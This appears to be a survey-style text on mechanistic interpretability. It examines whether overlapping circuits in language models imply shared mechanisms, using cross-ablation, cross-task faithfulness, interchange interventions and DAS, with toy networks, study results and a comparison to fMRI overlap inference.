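Suppose task A depends on f₂ and task B on f₃. Both tasks use both neurons, so the Jaccard index is 1. Setting the second neuron to zero makes f₂ and f₃ produce the same activity, (−0.5, 0), so the network can no longer distinguish them. The ablation damages both tasks even though they depend on different features. In the two-unit network discussed earlier, a change of basis gave each task its own unit, but no change of basis can give three features their own axes in two dimensions.

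Two tasks might share neurons because they are unrelated, which makes overlap especially hard to interpret. Features interfere only when they occur together, so a network can store features on the same neurons with the least interference if they never appear in the same context. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) extends the point to attention heads: if a head serves several functions, ablation shows that it matters but not which function it serves.

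Other evidence supports the opposite explanation, that a part appears in many tasks because it does one general job. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads that helped with different grammatical relations in different language pairs. It suggests that the outputs of these heads share some component, but leaves identifying it to future work.

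### Different outputs for different tasks

A head may do the same kind of work in two tasks but write something different in each. The lexical task heads in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* write words that describe the task. One head in Llama 3.1 8B writes words like "cities" when the model has to name a capital and "companies" when it has to name a product's maker. Another writes "opposite" for antonyms and "multiple" for plurals.

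Most of a task's lexical task heads are the same for instructions and examples. To test whether they also play the same role, the researchers recorded the heads' average activity on one kind of prompt and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which does not specify a task. The model then named the capital more often, and the improvement was similar whichever kind of prompt the activity came from. Activity from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some of these heads.

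This is good evidence that the heads play the same role across different wordings of one task. Whether they play the same role in both tasks depends on how broadly one describes that role. "Indicate which kind of answer the prompt asks for" fits both tasks, since one asks for cities and the other for companies. This description has some support, because strengthening the heads' output led later heads to retrieve the right answer more often. But the narrower description "write that the answer is a city" fits only one of the tasks, and someone who wants to edit the model's knowledge of capitals would need to know the difference.

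### Same heads, same facts, another instruction

The tasks in these studies differ in wording and content, so a head might behave differently only because it receives different text. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, avoided most of this problem by changing only the instruction between tasks. Each prompt states whether each of three connections in a small network is present: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One task is to determine whether both steps of the path from A to B to C exist, and the other is to determine whether A connects directly to C.

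In each of five models, they selected three heads, H1 to H3, from early to late, and one later point in the residual stream. For each of these sites they found a direction along which its activity differs between the two instructions. They then pushed a head's output along its direction, first up and then down by δ = 2 standard deviations, and measured the position zⱼ of a later site j along its own direction. The influence of head i on site j is

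Iᵢⱼ = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 2δ

If the later site j is at 0.06 after the upward push and at −0.02 after the downward push, the influence is 0.08/4 = 0.02, so a shift of one standard deviation in the head moves site j by 0.02 standard deviations. The push can reach site j through any part in between, so the measure does not isolate a direct connection.

In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, a change of instruction altered the influence of H1 as follows:

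| Influence of H1 on | Path task | Direct-connection task |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| The later point in the residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

H1 had more than twice as much influence on H3 in the direct-connection task as in the other, although the facts were the same. The size of the change varied between models. Mohapatra and Bassett treat each task's influence values as a vector and measure the angle between the two vectors, which is zero if the values keep the same proportions. For influences among the three heads alone, the angle was about 31° in Qwen3 14B but less than half a degree in Gemma 2 9B.

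They then changed the task without changing the written instruction. For this they used two simpler tasks, one to report whether fact 1 reads "present" and the other to report whether fact 2 does. They averaged the difference in activity between the two instructions over many prompts and added it to the residual stream at an early layer. The written instruction was still to report fact 1, but both Gemma and Qwen now answered according to fact 2 on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. Random edits of the same size never changed the answer.

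The edit also changed what the heads responded to. The table shows the mean squared difference in H3's output when a fact switched between "absent" and "present".

| Response of H3 to | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1, Gemma | 16.4 | 0.1 |
| Fact 2, Gemma | 0.2 | 16.7 |
| Fact 1, Qwen | 63.4 | 2.1 |
| Fact 2, Qwen | 1.6 | 66.3 |

To find out whether later parts also use a head's output differently, Mohapatra and Bassett tried to predict H3's behaviour from H2's. For each prompt, they pushed H2 in two directions and recorded how H3 changed. They used the results to build a response map, a matrix that converts any change in H2 into a predicted change in H3. They made one map before the edit and one after it. They then replaced H2's output with its output from a run where one fact was different, and checked how well each map predicted the resulting change in H3.

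The map for the current condition predicted better than the average of the two maps. If H3 used H2's output in the same way before and after the edit, the two maps would be equal, and averaging them would not make the predictions worse.

| Error, where 1 means predicting no change in H3 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two maps | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Map for the current condition | 0.18 | 0.81 |
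| Reduction in error | 53.6% | 5.0% |

The Gemma result is strong evidence that the link between the two heads depends on the task. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because even the better map removed only about a fifth of the error. The small improvement could mean that the link barely changed or that the maps describe it badly.

These results show that a head's weights do not fix its role. Reading fact 1 and reading fact 2 could still be the same mechanism. A simple algorithm for both tasks has one variable for the number of the requested fact and another for its content. In terms of this algorithm, H3 carries the content of the requested fact in both tasks, and the edit changes the number from 1 to 2. H3 has one role, rather than two, if we describe roles by the algorithm's variables instead of by specific facts. This interpretation is less natural for the path and direct-connection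 tasks, because the path task has to combine two facts.

A head's influence can also change within a single task. Mohapatra and Bassett used the same instruction each time to ask versions of Gemma and Qwen trained further on such graphs whether two connections were both present. They perturbed H2 to imitate the appearance of one connection. The imitated connection could decide the answer only if the other connection was present. When it was, H3's mean squared response was 1.4 times as large in Gemma and 1.5 times as large in Qwen as when it was absent. A difference in influence between two tasks therefore needs to be compared with the differences between prompts for one task, just as an overlap needs to be compared with repeated extractions.

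The selected heads also had little effect on the answer. Restoring the original output of H2 or H3 after the edit reversed at most 1.6% of the shift in the answer scores. The heads' responses to the edit show that roles can change, but other parts of the model must account for most of the change in behaviour.

### Reusing a computation without reusing the parts

A model may also use the same kind of computation for two tasks but carry it out in different heads. Merullo and colleagues repeated part of their study in larger models, comparing the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer in IOI with the ten in Colored Objects. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also behaved as mover heads on Colored Objects, and a fifth behaved as a negative mover head. These heads could play the same role in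 both tasks, but the model relied most on different heads for each task. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more possible routes, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads.

Zhang and colleagues found similar IOI circuits in two models with no parts in common. GPT-2 small was trained on English text, and CPM, a model of the same design, was trained on Chinese. Their circuits had mostly the same types of heads in the same order, but GPT-2 small had negative mover heads, while CPM instead had a head that lowers the score of the repeated name.

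The reverse can happen in a recurrent network, which processes an input step by step and feeds its own activity back in at each step. Mohapatra and Bassett compare their findings to recurrent models of decisions, where the state of the network determines how the same sensory input contributes to a choice. A one-unit example shows how this can work. At each step, the network receives a motion reading m and a colour reading c, and it has to report the total of one or the other. Its unit s follows the rule

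new s = old s + g × m + (1 − g) × c

where the instruction sets g to 1 for the motion task and to 0 for the colour task. If the motion readings are 3, 1 and −2 and the colour readings are 1, 1 and 4, the unit ends at 2 in the motion task and at 6 in the colour task.

This unit adds up readings in both tasks, and the output uses the total in the same way. Only the input changes, from motion in one task to colour in the other. A researcher who looked only at what the unit responds to would see a completely different role in each task. To discover that the network reuses the computation, the researcher would have to find the rule by which the unit's activity changes over time.

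### What a claim about roles requires

A researcher who wants to claim that a shared part has the same role in two tasks needs to establish several things:

- A description of the role, chosen before the test, that specifies what information the part carries and which later parts use it.
- The same input: changing that information changes the part's output in both tasks, and changing other information does not.
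- The same use: the part's output affects corresponding later parts in the same way, with differences no larger than those between prompts for one task.
- Coverage: the parts that pass these tests account for most of the effect of the shared subnetwork on both tasks.

The description of a head's role also has to be specific enough that an experiment could show it is wrong. "Passes on relevant information" fits almost any head in any task, so confirming it in both tasks would not show that the head plays the same role in each. The description of the IOI circuit was more informative because it predicted what would happen to the mover heads in Colored Objects when the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours.

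Suppose a model has one head that carries the second number in both 47 + 12 and 47 − 12. Changing the 12 to 13 changes the head's output in the same way in both tasks, so the head passes the test for the same input. But the change raises the sum and lowers the difference, so the model must later use that output differently. If the head feeds a part that combines the number with its sign, both tasks may share every step after that, because subtracting 12 is the same as adding −12. If it feeds one set of parts for addition and another for subtraction, the tasks share little more than the reading of the numbers. The head looks the same under either arrangement, so the researcher has to follow its output through the model to find out which one the model uses.

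## Causal tests that go beyond counting shared parts

Tracing a shared head's output by hand takes a lot of work for each pair of tasks. Researchers can also use more general tests, which intervene on the network and compare the effects on the two tasks. They can ablate one task's circuit and look for damage to the other task, run one task's circuit on the other task, ablate only the parts that both circuits contain, or copy a value from a run of one task into a run of the other. These tests are listed roughly in order of how strongly a positive result supports a shared mechanism, from weakest to strongest.

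The two-unit network from earlier, in which h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, shows what each test can miss. Task A is to report a, and task B is to report b. Suppose the network also has units h₃ = c and h₄ = d, which are used to report c and d in two other tasks but aren't needed for A or B. The circuits for A and B both consist of h₁ and h₂, but their answers depend on different inputs, so a reliable test for a shared mechanism should come out negative.

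### Cross-ablation

In a cross-ablation, researchers switch off the circuit for task A and measure the damage to task B, then do the reverse. If performance on B drops, B depends on something in A's circuit. In the two-unit network with a = 6 and b = 2, setting h₁ and h₂ to 0 changes both answers to 0, so the network passes this test.

Almost any pair of tasks can pass a cross-ablation test if their circuits contain general-purpose components, as the tiny specificity gap of Li and Subramani's EAP-IG component circuits suggests. Cross-ablation also doesn't identify which of the ablated parts caused the damage. Ablating task A's circuit may hurt performance on task B by removing a part that only A's circuit contains, either because the extraction for B missed that part or because its absence disturbed later layers.

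A negative result is more informative. If B still works normally with all of A's circuit disabled, the two tasks are very unlikely to use the same steps on the same parts, unless backup parts have taken over. But they could still use the same steps on different parts, as with the separate adders for prices and distances.

### Running one task's circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness measures whether one task's circuit is enough for another task. To try B's circuit on task A, researchers run the model on a clean prompt from task A. They leave the edges in B's circuit alone and replace the activity on all other edges with activity from the corrupted version of the same prompt. For each pair of prompts, Kisako and colleagues compute

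F(A, B) = (m with B's circuit − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

and then take the average over task A's prompts. Here m is the metric, such as a difference between two logits, and the clean and corrupted values come from the full model. If the full model scores 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and B's circuit alone scores 2, the faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75.

A score of 1 means B's circuit does as well on task A as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on the corrupted prompt. Scores can fall outside this range, as 125 of 817 did in one set of measurements, with values from −0.85 to 2.49. Very high or low scores can arise when the clean and corrupted values are close together, because the formula then divides by a small number. Kisako and colleagues also divide some of their scores by F(A, A), the faithfulness of A's own circuit. If A's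 own circuit scores only 0.2 and B's scores 0.15, B's normalised score is 0.75, although neither circuit explains much of the model's behaviour.

The test takes only the mask, the list of edges to keep, from task B. As Kisako and colleagues point out, all the activity comes from task A's own clean and corrupted prompts. A high score therefore shows that the edges in B's circuit can carry the information that task A needs. It doesn't show that B's computation works on task A, because those edges may carry different information when the model performs task B.

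In the two-unit network, we can test A's circuit on task B, using the output as the metric. The clean input has b = 2 and the corrupted input has b = 5, while a is 6 in both. With h₁ and h₂ at their clean values, the output is 2 and the faithfulness is (2 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 1. If we keep h₃ at its clean value instead, the output is 5 and the faithfulness is 0. The test correctly rejects h₃, the circuit for reporting c, but gives a perfect score to h₁ and h₂, the circuit for reporting a.

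Hanna and colleagues justify measuring cross-task faithfulness by assuming that if a model uses the same mechanism for two tasks, each task's circuit should work on the other task. Failure is therefore evidence against a shared mechanism, provided that both circuits were extracted well. But success does not imply a shared mechanism, because a circuit can work on the other task for other reasons.

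### Two mechanisms in one circuit

A circuit may work on two tasks because it contains a separate mechanism for each. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao created such circuits deliberately. They extracted one circuit from Llama 3.1 8B for addition, another for entity binding, where the model must name the object in a particular box, and a third from a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both tasks. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges.

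| Prompts used to extract the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, although neither single-task circuit did well on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The extraction method had combined parts of two circuits, which was not apparent from the faithfulness scores.

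This doesn't always happen. When Rai and colleagues used plain edge attribution patching instead of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Where mixing does happen, the two kinds of prompts don't have to be equally common. In GPT-2 small, a circuit extracted from a dataset with 30% IOI prompts and 70% sequence-completion prompts was 88% as faithful on IOI as a dedicated IOI circuit. So if the model handles a sizeable minority of the prompts for task B in the same way as task A, B's circuit could work on A even if the model handles most of B's prompts differently.

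Rai and colleagues propose scoring the edges for each prompt separately, grouping prompts with similar scores, and extracting one circuit per group. The grouping separated prompts from different tasks without using task labels. It was less reliable for finer differences within a task, where the resulting circuits were often no more clearly specialised than circuits extracted from random groups.

A circuit extracted for one task can also score well on another because the two tasks often have the same answer. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string operations and extracted a circuit of neurons for each. One operation copies a string, and another swaps its first and last symbols. Swapping turns P Q R S T into T Q R S P, which matches the copy in three of the five symbols. The copy circuit mostly kept copying when tested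 on the swap task, so its faithfulness was 0.64 over all symbols but only 0.01 over the symbols where the correct outputs differ.

Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing the circuit's probabilities for all possible symbols with those of the full model, so their scores are on a different scale from the ones above. When they tested the copy circuit on the swap task, they set the neurons outside the circuit to their average activity during copying. These averages may have pushed the model towards copying, so a low score could reflect them as well as the choice of neurons. Using averages from the swap task would have separated these two effects.

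Even a circuit's success on a task it was not extracted for can be hard to explain. The circuits for repeating and reversing a whole string could not individually perform "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but their union performed it with 78% accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign of modularity, and suggest that adding neurons from one circuit may shift the other's activity towards a form that suits another task the model knows. If so, the union's success would not mean that repeating and reversing each contain part of the echo mechanism.

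### How well overlap predicts transfer

If overlap reliably predicted cross-task faithfulness, researchers would not need to measure faithfulness directly. Hanna and colleagues compared the two in 2024 on nine tasks in GPT-2 small. For each task, they used the smallest circuit they had found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Across pairs of tasks, cross-task faithfulness correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83.

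These correlations are high, but they owe much to the easy cases. Most pairs had little in common and a faithfulness near zero. A few were close relatives, such as three versions of a task where the model has to produce a number larger than an earlier one, and these had both high overlap and high faithfulness. In between, overlap said little about what would happen:

| Circuit → task | Node overlap | Faithfulness |
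|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy → country of a given capital | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Country of a given capital → hypernymy | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| Larger price → larger number in a list, and the reverse | 0.64 | High both ways |

Each pair of tasks has one Jaccard index but two faithfulness values, one for each direction, so the index alone cannot predict both 0.61 and 0.2. Hanna and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the size of the hypernymy circuit. In an extreme case, if a 58-node circuit lay wholly inside a 100-node circuit, the index would be 0.58. The larger circuit would contain everything needed for the smaller one's task, but the smaller circuit could lack 42 nodes needed for the larger one's task.

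In *Circuit Compositions*, some pairs with higher overlap transferred worse. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting every symbol by one place had the high overlap noted earlier (0.36 to 0.42), and about 60% of the smaller circuit in each pair was also in the larger. Yet they transferred less well than other circuits. The swap circuit reversed strings correctly only 27% of the time, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit, while the circuit for repeating a string copied strings with 90% accuracy.

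The tasks themselves are probably part of the explanation. All three operations move symbols to new positions, which may require many of the same neurons, but each operation moves them to different positions. If the shared neurons handle symbols and positions in general, and a smaller set determines which symbol goes where, the overlap would be high but the answers would still be wrong. Repeating a string, however, requires first writing it out once, which is also what copying requires. Size may also matter, since the copy circuit was the smallest of the ten and lay largely inside the others. Consistent with this, the repeat and swap circuits could copy, but the copy circuit could not repeat or swap.

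*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* provides the largest comparison, with 136 pairs of variants. The variants in each pair belong to the same task but differ in one respect, such as the number of people in an IOI prompt or the position of the relevant box in a list. Rai and colleagues tested one variant's circuit on the other variant and compared its faithfulness with that of the other variant's own circuit. They counted the transfer as failed if the transferred circuit's faithfulness was lower by more than random variation in the test prompts would explain, typically about 0.06.

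| Do the circuits work on each other's variant? | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, both ways | 43 | 0.54 |
| One way only | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither way | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap doesn't distinguish transfer in both directions from transfer in one. It is lower where transfer fails both ways, but still far above the 0.026 expected for random sets of edges of this size. For comparison, two circuits extracted from separate halves of a single variant's prompts had an overlap of 0.58. On the rescaled measure introduced earlier, where 0 is chance and 1 is the agreement between repeated extractions, the median is 0.93 for transfer in both directions, 0.95 for transfer in one and 0.77 for transfer in neither. Someone who saw only the 0.77 would probably conclude that the two variants use nearly the same circuit.

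One pair of circuits can transfer better than another pair that overlaps more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three had an overlap of 0.36, yet each worked as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. Two IOI circuits in the same model, one for prompts with three people and one for prompts with an extra sentence, had an overlap of 0.47, but neither worked on the other's prompts.

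### Why transfer can work in only one direction

The one-way transfers in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* need a different explanation from the hypernymy case, because all the circuits had the same number of edges. In one group of prompts, each prompt gives the locations of eight objects, and Qwen2.5 7B has to name the contents of one box. The circuit for the first box in the list had a faithfulness of 0.27 on prompts about the eighth box, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. But the eighth box's circuit scored 1.22 on prompts about the first box, higher than the 0.80 of the first box's own circuit.

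These two circuits had an edge overlap of 0.41. Because they are the same size, each shares about 58% of its edges with the other, so neither contains the other. The circuit for the eighth box must include enough of the edges that matter for the first box, while the circuit for the first box lacks some that the eighth requires. Cross-task faithfulness alone doesn't show whether one mechanism contains the other or the two only partly overlap.

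An overlap index that treats all edges as equal will miss differences in their importance. For example, Hanna and colleagues note that few circuits work without the edge from the input to the first MLP block. They suggest weighting edges by their importance scores, and encourage researchers to publish those scores. Kisako and colleagues likewise suspect that a few important edges support several tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, their circuit for spelling out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" in words could also calculate the result reasonably well, although the overlap between circuits for spelling out and calculating was unremarkable. They think the spelling circuit included unnecessary edges because its size was fixed in advance. The smallest circuits that reached 85% faithfulness on their own task transferred less.

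The studies also disagree about overlap because they compare different kinds of pairs. Hanna and colleagues included both unrelated tasks and near-duplicates, which are easy to tell apart by overlap. Rai and colleagues compared variants of single tasks, nearly all of which had moderate to high overlap. Overlap therefore varied less, which makes any correlation with it harder to detect. Overlap did follow transfer within one series of variants, the eight box positions in Qwen2.5 7B. It fell from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and last, and transfer also weakened with distance.

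Rai and colleagues also reduced transfer to a yes or no, which can make small differences look large. The circuit for the eighth box counted as failing on the fourth because it scored 0.92, while the fourth box's own circuit scored 0.98. The fourth box's circuit also failed on the eighth, but there it scored 0.63, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. Only this second failure suggests that the circuit lacks something important. The threshold also allows for chance differences between test prompts but not for differences between repeated extractions, so extracting a new circuit for the same variant might reverse the results that were close to the threshold.

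### Ablating only the shared parts

Cross-ablation and cross-task faithfulness both use whole circuits, so neither isolates the overlap. Researchers can instead ablate only the parts that appear in both circuits and measure the damage to each task. As a control, they ablate other sets with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks from similar layers:

excess damage = loss from ablating the shared parts − average loss from ablating the control sets

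If ablating the shared parts causes large excess damage on both tasks, both depend on something in the shared set. It is debatable whether this is stronger evidence than cross-task faithfulness, because ablation shows that parts are necessary and faithfulness shows that they are sufficient. But one task's circuit may work on the other task because of parts outside the overlap. Ablating the shared parts at least tests the overlap that researchers want to interpret.

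General-purpose components can also pass this test if they matter more than the control sets. Researchers therefore also need to test the components on a third task that should not share the proposed mechanism, such as copying numbers when the claim concerns addition and subtraction.

The two-unit network still gives a positive result with both controls. Setting h₁ and h₂ to 0 ruins tasks A and B, while setting h₃ and h₄ to 0 affects neither. The network can still do the further tasks of reporting c and d when h₁ and h₂ are set to 0, so the shared units are not general-purpose parts.

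Looking at the size and direction of the errors, instead of just counting them, helps only a little. Ablating h₁ lowers both answers by the same amount, as if the tasks had lost the same contribution. Ablating h₂ lowers task A's answer and raises task B's, which is the only hint of the difference between the tasks. This pattern would be a reason to examine h₂, but opposite errors can also occur when two tasks share most of a computation. For example, if one head supplied the second number to both addition and subtraction, ablating it might cause opposite errors.

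### Carrying a value from one task into another

Interchange interventions test what the shared parts represent, as well as whether the tasks need them. The software library *pyvene* (2024) treats the term as another name for activation patching. To test for a shared mechanism, however, researchers first hypothesize what a variable is, where the network stores it, and how each task uses it. They then record its value in a run of task A, insert it into a run of task B, and check whether task B's answer changes to the predicted one.

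Suppose a network adds prices and distances with a single adder, which has one unit for the carry. In a price run, 38 + 24 produces a carry. In a distance run, 21 + 13 produces no carry, and the answer is 34. If the researcher inserts the carry from the price run into the distance run, the network should answer 44. This is a demanding prediction because damage to the adder could produce many other wrong answers. If the network has a separate adder for each task, inserting the carry into the price adder during the distance run will leave the answer at 34.

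In the two-unit network, u = (h₁ + h₂)/2 carries a and v = (h₁ − h₂)/2 carries b. A source run of task A has a = 1 and b = 5, so h₁ = 6, h₂ = −4 and u = 1. The run that receives this u has a = 6 and b = 2, so its own values are u = 6 and v = 2. Replacing only u gives h₁ = 1 + 2 = 3 and h₂ = 1 − 2 = −1. Task B's answer is still (3 + 1)/2 = 2, but task A's answer, read from the same altered state, changes from 6 to (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

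| Change to the receiving run | Task A's answer | Task B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| Insert u from the source | 1 | 2 |
| Insert both h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1 | 5 |
| Insert the source's u in place of v | 6 | 1 |

The second row shows, as the other tests did not, that the variable that determines task A's answer plays no part in task B. Both hidden units change, but in a way that affects only task A.

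The last two rows show how a careless intervention could wrongly suggest a shared mechanism. Inserting both units makes task B's answer match the source run, but only because the units carry b as well as a. The more activity researchers move, the less a success reveals about any particular variable. In the last row, task B's answer becomes 1, the value of a in the source run, because the intervention reads the value in one place and writes it in another. This shows that the network copies a stored number to its output in both tasks, but from different places, which would be evidence for a duplicated step rather than a shared one.

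Even a well-designed intervention tests only the variable it moves. Moving the second number between an addition and a subtraction could show that both tasks store and read that number in the same way, but not that they share the later steps. To support the claim that the tasks share an algorithm, researchers would have to run such tests on each of the algorithm's variables and compare the results with those for rival algorithms.

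### Interchange interventions in language models

Researchers don't know in advance which direction in a large model carries a variable, so distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. They freeze the model and adjust a direction, or a small set of directions, until exchanging the activity along it has the intended effect on the output. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example from grammar. In "Who did she see?", the question word fills the role of the object, so the sentence can end after "see". Without a filler, the model predicts an object such as "him". The hypothesised variable is whether a filler is present. If researchers move the activity along the learned direction from a sentence with a filler into one without, the model should become more likely to predict the question mark and less likely to predict "him".

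*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) uses distributed alignment search (DAS) to compare several filler-gap constructions. The researchers learn a direction from all but one of the constructions and test it on the one left out. They divide its effect on that construction by its average effect on the training constructions, so a direction that works equally well on the new construction scores 1. A direction that fails there may have captured something peculiar to the training sentences. The paper concludes that the constructions share some structure.

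Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how models separate what is true in reality from what is true in a painting, a belief, a memory or a hypothetical situation. A typical prompt states that a cup is blue in reality and green in the painting. They looked for a small set of directions that determines which colour the model reports. A set learned on one kind of context also controlled the answer in the others, much more than random directions did. Their transfer index ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 across three model families.

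This comes closer to showing a shared mechanism than any overlap count, since the same directions have a specific and predictable effect in several kinds of context. But the contexts are more alike than most pairs of tasks, because all the main prompts contain two statements about an object's colour and the model chooses from the same four colours. Steele and colleagues also claim only that the part that selects which context to read from is shared. Learning the directions on one kind of context and testing them on another shows that the variable has the same location in both. A stricter test would also take the value from a run with one kind of context and insert it into a run with another.

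*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes a similar test for computer programs. The researchers try to make a model write a different function in the same programming language. They estimate the necessary change in the model's activity using only languages other than the one they test. If the change still works, information about the function must have carried over from those languages. In a further test, they start from a prompt that specifies neither function nor language, and add one change for the function and one for the language. Success would mean that the model can combine the two pieces of information even though the researchers estimated the changes separately.

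DAS can produce false positives of its own. If the search is flexible enough, researchers may find activity that has the desired effect even if the model never uses it as the hypothesis says. Steele and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and others that any network can match any algorithm if the translation between them can take any form. They therefore searched only for linear directions and compared these with random ones. Testing on a kind of context not used in the search also helps, because a direction that merely fits the training prompts is unlikely to work elsewhere.

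Causal tests can produce false negatives just as easily, as *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) shows. The models infer a task, such as putting words in capitals or doubling a number, from examples in the prompt. The researchers tried to make a model switch to a second task by inserting activity from that task's prompts. A simple classifier could identify the task perfectly from the activity at a single token, but replacing that activity never switched the task in any of the 28 layers. Deleting it didn't hurt performance either, so the model didn't need it.

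When the researchers replaced the activity at all the example answers at once, the switch worked in up to 96% of cases at layer 8 but hardly worked by layer 16. A team that had tried only one token, or only late layers, would have wrongly concluded that the task could not be transferred. An intervention should therefore succeed within each task before its failure between tasks counts as evidence against a shared mechanism.

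Transfer in that study averaged only 16.7% over 56 ordered pairs of tasks. It was high among tasks whose answers have a similar form, such as capitalising a word and repeating it, and close to zero for judging sentiment and naming antonyms. A successful switch means that the model stores the identity of both tasks in a compatible way, but the model can still carry out each task with entirely different parts.

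### Trying the tests on networks with a known answer

Researchers could find out how often these tests mislead by running them on networks whose mechanisms they know. Mondorf and colleagues took a step toward this by writing a program for each of four string operations and compiling each program into the weights of a separate transformer. Their extraction method recovered every neuron that the compiled programs used. But because each network performed only one operation, this confirms only that the method can find the circuit for a single task, and doesn't test whether it can detect a mechanism that two tasks share.

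Bayat Makou and colleagues came closer by training small transformers to copy or recall an answer. Their transfer test, a version of cross-task faithfulness, distinguished the two mechanisms, but these also used separate parts. No published study seems to have run the four tests on networks deliberately built to share a computation, duplicate it, or use the same units for different computations.

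Such networks would not have to be complicated. The invented examples already show what the tests should find:

| Test | One adder for prices and distances | Two copies of the adder | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-ablation | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Cross-task faithfulness | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Ablating the shared parts | Positive | No shared parts | Positive |
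| Interchange at the same location | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Interchange between matching locations | Not needed | Positive | Positive for copying a value |

Only the interchange interventions distinguish the single adder from the two-unit network. The results would be less clear in a trained model, where backup parts could hide the effects of damage and extraction errors could lower faithfulness even if the tasks share everything. Researchers could add these complications to the built networks one at a time, for example by giving the shared adder a spare carry unit, and measure how often each test still gives the right answer.

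## The same inference in brain imaging

Brain researchers make the same inference when they conclude that two tasks use the same process because both activate the same region. They were debating this inference well before anyone compared circuits in language models, and they have re-examined several well-known overlaps with finer methods.

### Voxels and activation maps

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity through changes in the blood. When neurons in an area become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the change. The scanner gives one reading for each voxel, a box of tissue usually 2 to 4 millimetres wide. A voxel 3 millimetres wide contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

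To map a task, researchers scan people while they do it and while they do something else, such as resting or doing an easier version. For each voxel, the researchers calculate a t-statistic, which is the average difference between the two conditions divided by the uncertainty of that average. Voxels with a t-statistic above a chosen threshold count as active. Researchers can then measure the overlap of two maps with the Jaccard index, dividing the number of voxels active in both maps by the number active in at least one.

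The result depends heavily on the control condition. If researchers compare a reasoning task with rest, the map will include activity from seeing the screen, paying attention and pressing a button, which almost every task requires. This activity cancels out if people also see a screen and press a button in the control condition. The control condition thus serves the same purpose as the corrupted prompt in activation patching.

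### How averaging produces overlap

Suppose every voxel in a region has 30,000 neurons that respond only to task A and another 30,000 that respond only to task B. Both tasks raise every voxel's reading by the same amount, so the two maps are identical. The Jaccard index is then 1 over voxels but 0 over neurons.

Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, list other ways fMRI can create false overlap. A voxel may lie across the border between two regions. Neighbouring voxels share blood vessels, so activity in one can raise the reading in the next. Researchers also blur the images to reduce noise, and the blurring spreads each activation outwards.

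Averaging over people adds to the problem because brains differ in shape and organisation. Suppose four people each have a row of five voxels. The first person uses voxel 1 for task A and voxel 2 for task B, the second uses voxels 2 and 3, the third 3 and 4, and the fourth 4 and 5. No one uses the same voxel for both tasks. But if the group map includes every voxel that is active in at least one person, task A covers voxels 1 to 4 and task B covers voxels 2 to 5, so they share three voxels out of five, an index of 0.6. Real group maps require more consistent activity than this, which reduces the false overlap, but blurring the images adds some of it back.

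Researchers can avoid this source of overlap by comparing the tasks within each person. Thye, Hoffman and Mirman (2024) did so in *The neural basis of naturalistic semantic and social cognition*, using scans of people watching films. They mapped the responses to social content and to meaning in general, and found that the overlap varied widely from person to person.

### The same map for rotating hands and drawing conclusions

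Hugdahl, Raichle and colleagues (2015), in *On the existence of a generalized non-specific task-dependent network*, describe how one of them compared the brain maps from nine of his laboratory's studies. The tasks included mental arithmetic, sorting cards by a hidden rule and listening for an odd tone, and each study had different participants. The maps looked so similar that he first thought something had gone wrong with the data.

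Hugdahl and colleagues then compared the map for one of these tasks, in which people judged whether two pictures of rotated hands showed the same hand, with another group's map for logical deduction, which used arguments such as "if p then q; p; therefore q". They compared the maps by eye, without calculating an index, and call them identical for all practical purposes. It is more likely that both tasks engage a general-purpose network than that people rotate hands by deduction. Hugdahl and colleagues believe this network becomes active whenever a task makes demands on a person. In the terms used for circuits, the second premise fails because unrelated tasks overlap just as much.

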